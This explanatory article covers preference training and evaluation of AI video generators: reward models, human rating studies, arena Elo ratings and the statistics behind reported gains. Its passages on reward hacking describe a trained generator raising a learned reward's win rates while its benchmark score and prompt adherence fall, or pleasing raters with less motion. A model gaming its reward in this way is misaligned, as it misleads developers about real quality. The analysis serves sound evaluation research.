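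The researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They had a generator make several videos per prompt, ranked them by a weighted sum of the two scores, and fine-tuned the generator on the best. Helpfulness clearly improved, but harmlessness changed little. They point out that a video generator, unlike a language model, has no obvious way to decline a harmful request and explain why. They also trained a model to detect harmful combinations of prompt and video, and it matched human judgements 82.94% of the time. A service could use such a model to withhold videos after generation.

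A weighted sum also lets enough helpfulness make up for any amount of harm. Suppose one video scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and another scores 0.5 and 0. With equal weights, subtracting harm from helpfulness gives 1 and 0.5, so the harmful video ranks higher. A fixed limit of 1 on harm would exclude it regardless of its helpfulness. Kuaishou's reward comes closer to a fixed limit for video quality, since training can increase the penalty for falling short until videos meet the required level.

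Someone still has to set the limit. Dai and colleagues note that judgements of harm vary with culture and education, so a limit learned from pooled labels again averages over people who disagree. But the limit can't be left to each user's taste, as visual style can, because the user requesting a degrading video would then decide whether the person shown in it is protected.

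## How can anyone tell whether the alignment worked?

Without a formula for a good video, developers can't prove mathematically that training has made a generator's videos better. They rely instead on automatic scores, controlled studies with human raters, and public websites where visitors vote for the video they prefer. Most published results rely on automatic scores because they are the cheapest.

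### Testing with the score used in training

When Liu and colleagues tested Flow-DPO, they used VideoReward both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. A high win rate in this test shows that the generator has learned what VideoReward scores highly, but not how much of the change people would notice or like.

Liu and colleagues deliberately treated VideoReward as the correct answer in both training and evaluation so that they could compare training methods fairly, citing Rafailov and colleagues' work on DPO as a precedent. If they had trained on human labels and judged the results with VideoReward, a method could have lost simply because VideoReward's ratings differed from the annotators'. Their setup can test which method learns a given preference best, but not whether that preference was worth learning.

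A simple model gives an idea of how much such a test can exaggerate. Suppose a reward model's score is a video's quality, as people see it, plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions. The correlation ρ between score and quality then determines how often the reward model picks the better of two videos:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

VideoReward matched people's choices in 73.59% of pairs without ties, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.675 between its scores and video quality. If a developer favours high-scoring videos, quality rises by ρ², or about 0.46 points, for each point of score. The other 0.54 points are error, because some videos score well only by luck. VideoReward's scores would include the full point, while scores from a second reward model with unrelated errors would rise by only 0.46 on average. This estimate applies to mild selection among the original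 videos. Stronger optimisation can give worse results, as in reward hacking.

Reward hacking may not show up in the win rates. On VBench's prompts, VideoReward scored the version of Flow-DPO that Liu and colleagues call reward-hacked above the original model in 88% of comparisons on visual quality, 82% on motion and 51% on text alignment, but its VBench total fell by more than two points. The win rates showed the loss of text alignment only on two other sets of prompts.

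A separate automatic judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the critic used in training. In *Diffusion-DRF*, that critic and one of the judges, VideoReward, come from the same family of vision-language models, so they may overlook some of the same faults. The method also raised the VBench-2.0 total of a second generator, CogVideoX, from 49.52 to 51.89. Repeating the experiment on another generator makes chance a less likely explanation for the improvement, but it can't correct a fault in the benchmark.

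Choosing when to stop training can also inflate a score. For every method, *Diffusion-DRF* reports the saved version of the generator that scored best on VBench-2.0, which is also the benchmark used for the final comparison. Suppose ten saved versions are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.26, the spread between Diffusion-DRF's three runs. The best score of the ten will be 0.40 points too high on average. That is small compared with Diffusion-DRF's gain of 2.39 points, but about the same as the 0.37-point gap between Flow-GRPO and Flow-DPO in the same experiment.

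### 9,600 judgements

People's judgments can differ from benchmark scores. For example, LiFT's small model beat a larger one on all 16 VBench dimensions but had at most a modest lead when people compared the videos. *Diffusion-DRF* therefore treats its human study as the main independent evidence and describes it in unusual detail.

The evaluation used 200 prompts drawn at random from the VideoGen-Eval collection, with three pairs of videos for each. In every pair, the original and the trained generator started from the same random seed, the number that determines the initial noise. Sixteen annotators each judged all 600 pairs, which gave 9,600 judgements. They didn't know which generator had made which video, and the order on the screen was random. They chose the video that better matched the prompt in its objects, attributes, numbers, actions and relations, or called a tie if neither was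 clearly better.

The trained generator won 29.0% of the judgements and the original 17.0%, while 54.0% were ties. There are several correct ways to state this result:

| Way of counting | Result for the trained generator |
|---|---|
| Share of all judgements | 29.0% |
| Lead over the original | +12.0 points |
| Share if each tie counts as half a win for both | 56.0% |
| Share without ties | 63.0% |
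| Share in which it did at least as well | 83.0% |

Annotators saw no clear difference in more than half of the judgements, so a reader who sees only the 63.0% may wrongly think that most people noticed an improvement. A generator that won 63% of judgements with no ties would have the same share of decisive votes, but its lead would be 26 points instead of 12. The 83.0% is even more flattering because it includes ties. Counted the same way, the original model scores 71.0%. Reporting wins, losses and ties together avoids these misunderstandings.

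The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from +5.0 to +19.0 points. If the 9,600 judgements were independent, it would run from about +10.7 to +13.3. But sixteen people judged each pair, and three pairs shared each prompt, so many judgements repeat much the same information. The researchers allowed for this, which made the interval about as wide as one from 350 independent judgements. The annotators also agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72), so more annotators would have added little, whereas more prompts would have narrowed the interval.

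VideoReward's scores also favoured the trained generator, preferring it in 53.3% of pairs and the original in 35.7%. Excluding ties, the trained generator won 59.9% of pairs, close to the annotators' 63.0%. But only 11.0% of pairs counted as ties, which the researchers defined as a score gap below 0.2. An automatic score can therefore favour the generator that viewers prefer and still greatly overstate how often they would see a difference.

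The study's annotators judged only how well the videos matched the prompt, so the result would not show whether the trained generator's videos had less motion or looked worse. The researchers compared the trained generator only with the original, and they acknowledge that they have not yet had people compare it with the strongest competing methods.

### What a study needs to report

Hiding the models' names prevents raters from favouring the one they expect to be better. But a watermark, a typical resolution or an unusual clip length can still reveal which model made a video, so careful researchers remove these differences too. When they compare a model before and after training, starting both videos from the same seed usually gives them a similar layout, which makes it easier to see what the training changed. Unrelated generators don't turn the same noise into similar scenes, so comparing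 them requires more videos per prompt to average out random variation.

The number of raters per pair also matters, as does how researchers settle disagreements. If a third person decides when two annotators disagree, as Liu and colleagues arranged for Flow-DPO, a chart of the final verdicts can't show how often the first two differed. An average across raters can't show how much they disagreed either, unless it comes with a measure of agreement.

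Raters need a separate question about movement, because they may prefer a nearly still clip for its lack of flaws, as DenseDPO's annotators often did. If they are asked only which video is better, a model can score higher by generating videos with less movement, and the result will look like an overall improvement. Separate questions about the amount of movement, how natural it looks and the picture quality would reveal that the videos have fewer flaws but less movement.

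Even a perfect study that compares videos in pairs would miss a loss of variety, because a rater who watches one video from each generator can't notice that one generator gives every scene the same look. To detect this, raters have to see several videos from each generator at once. VBench-2.0 has a diversity score for how much a generator's videos differ from one another. In the *Diffusion-DRF* experiments, this score fell from 58.6 to 29.5 after training on PickScore and to 52.4 after training on VideoReward, but rose to 64.4 with the paper's own method.

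### From public votes to a rating

Video arenas collect votes from anyone who visits. As *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a technical report on a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes the arena at Arena.AI, a visitor sees videos from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings in the style of chess Elo ratings. If R is a model's rating, the chance that A beats B on the usual Elo scale is

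P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, with one rating per generator instead of one score per video. A gap of 1 between Bradley–Terry scores corresponds to about 174 rating points.

*Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a report on an earlier version of the model, reproduces the 10 June 2025 ratings from another arena, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The table shows five of the models. In image-to-video, the generator animates a picture the user supplies.

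| Generator | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 1.0 (ByteDance) | 1314 | 1365 |
| Veo 3 Preview (Google) | 1253 | 1240 |
| Veo 2 (Google) | 1131 | 1118 |
| Kling 2.0 (Kuaishou) | 1114 | 1195 |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 1053 | 974 |

Seedance 1.0, the top-rated text-to-video model, led second-placed Veo 3 by 61 points, so the formula predicts that it would win 58.7% of their direct comparisons. Allowing for the uncertainty in both ratings, the range is roughly 57% to 61%.

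By 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 was first on both of Arena.AI's video leaderboards, with 1450 ± 15 points in text-to-video and 1449 ± 11 in image-to-video. The image-to-video rating was still preliminary, with 6,998 votes, and the order may have changed since. These ratings can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's, because Elo ratings have no fixed zero and each site sets its own. On Artificial Analysis's image-to-video list, Wan 2.1 probably served as the reference, since it had exactly 1000 points and no margin of error.

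How a site handles ties also changes a rating. If arena visitors had voted like the annotators in the *Diffusion-DRF* study, the trained generator would lead the original by 42 points on a site that counts a tie as half a win for each side, and by 93 points on a site that drops ties.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena visitors choose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of the people who will use a video generator, let alone of those who will watch its videos. Many are probably enthusiasts who enjoy comparing models. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of these visitors' preferences, but doesn't make those preferences more typical of other people's.

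The choice of prompts can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of votes on action scenes but only 40% on calm ones. If half the prompts call for action, A wins 55% of all votes and is 35 Elo points ahead. If only a fifth do, A wins 46% and is 28 points behind, with the same models and voters. The table above shows a similar reversal between its two columns. Veo 2 was 17 points ahead of Kling 2.0 when the models started from text, but 77 points behind when they started from an image.

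A single vote also combines everything a visitor noticed. Gao and colleagues say public votes often emphasise beauty over finer differences between models, so they developed their own criteria with film directors. They wrote 300 prompts for each of the two tasks, and had experts rate videos from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. Their paper, *Seedance 1.0*, reports that in text-to-video, Kling 2.1 had strong motion and picture quality but followed prompts less well, while Veo 3 looked realistic but was weaker on motion. A filmmaker and an advertiser could reasonably choose different models for these reasons, but one overall rating wouldn't show these differences. However, the findings come from a competitor, and the paper doesn't state how many experts took part or whether they knew which model had made each video.

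ByteDance draws a stronger conclusion from its later arena result than the votes support. *Seedance 2.0* treats a "rank spread" of first to first as a sign of consistently top performance across evaluation dimensions, but a rank spread normally gives the range of ranks that are plausible given the uncertainty in the votes. Visitors cast one overall vote, so the ranking doesn't show how the model did on motion, beauty or the match with the prompt separately. Like any pooled score, it also doesn't show whether the voters were unsure or divided.

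### What developers of deployed systems report

An arena compares complete products, which differ in size, training data, resolution and prompt-rewriting software as well as in preference training, so readers have to rely on the developers' own accounts to learn what the preference training contributed.

Gao and colleagues used three reward models for Seedance 1.0. The first scores how well a video matches the prompt and how stable its shapes are, the second scores motion, and the third scores beauty from selected frames. For the training data, annotators picked the best and worst videos on one criterion, provided the best one was no worse on the others. The developers then trained the generator to maximise the combined score directly. They repeated this over several rounds, also updating the reward models, and applied the same approach to the network that raises the videos' resolution.

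Seedance's developers report that their preference training method worked better than DPO, GRPO and PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning, but they give no figures for the comparison. As evidence that the training helped, they show rising reward curves and sample frames from before and after. Reward curves also rise during reward hacking, and the developers chose the samples. The expert ratings compare Seedance with rival products, so they don't isolate the effect of preference training either.

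Kuaishou trained its Kling models directly on people's choices, according to *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025). The team generated several videos from different noise for each input, had people select a better and a worse one, and trained the generator on these pairs with DPO over multiple rounds. The pairs focused on movement and on whether the picture stayed intact. The Flow-DPO experiments, which some members of the Kling team worked on, used VideoReward's choices instead. The team preferred DPO to GRPO because it avoids the computation needed to generate whole groups of videos during training. The report claims "significant improvements in video generation quality", but gives no figure alongside the claim.

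Two leading developers chose different methods, each for a plausible reason. Their reports show that preference training is a normal part of building a commercial video model, but people outside the companies can't use them to check which method works better or how much either one helps.

Results from a developer's own benchmark can also look more decisive than they are. In *RewardDance* (2025), a version of ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 trained with a new type of reward model scored 1.66 for how well its videos matched their prompts, compared with 1.63 for Veo 3.0 and 1.57 for Kling 2.1. People rated the videos, but the benchmark was ByteDance's own. If each average covered one video for each of 300 prompts, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 between two equally good models, which is larger than Seedance's 0.03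 lead over Veo.

Public votes are harder for a developer to influence because the voters don't work for the company. But ByteDance chose which day's leaderboard to print, and a company has little reason to pick a day when its model ranked third. A more informative test would enter two anonymous versions of the same model in an arena, one from before preference training and one from after. The difference between their ratings would measure how much the training changed the model's appeal to that site's voters, on the prompts used there.

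### A choice made in a few seconds

All of these human tests record what people choose soon after watching a pair of short clips. That is a reasonable measure if the clip is the final product and people will watch it once, but many users want to do other things with it, such as cut it into a film, place it in an advertisement or show it repeatedly on a website. Bright colours and a dramatic camera movement may help a clip win a quick comparison but become tiresome by the tenth viewing. A voter may not notice a slightly wrong product label that makes the clip useless to the company selling the product.

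Reliability also matters more when people use a model than when they vote on its clips. Suppose a filmmaker needs twelve clips of the same character. Model A's clips are more beautiful and win 60% of votes against model B's, but the character's face changes noticeably in 10% of them, compared with 5% for B. If these faults occur independently, the chance that all twelve clips are usable at the first attempt is 28% with A and 54% with B, so the filmmaker may be better off with B even though it loses the vote.

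Similarly, Gao and colleagues write that following instructions precisely is critical to whether people adopt a generated video, while public votes lean towards beauty. They don't report any data on adoption, but a developer could collect some by recording which videos people keep, edit, publish or generate again. These records would be ambiguous, because someone may keep a poor video for lack of time or generate another out of curiosity.

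A direct test would ask people to choose between clips from two generators without knowing which was which, complete a real project with each generator, and then say which they would use again. If their final answers mostly matched their first choices, quick comparisons would be an adequate and less expensive substitute for the full test. If they didn't, a developer could train a generator on millions of quick comparisons and rank first on leaderboards, but still make a tool that people find less useful.
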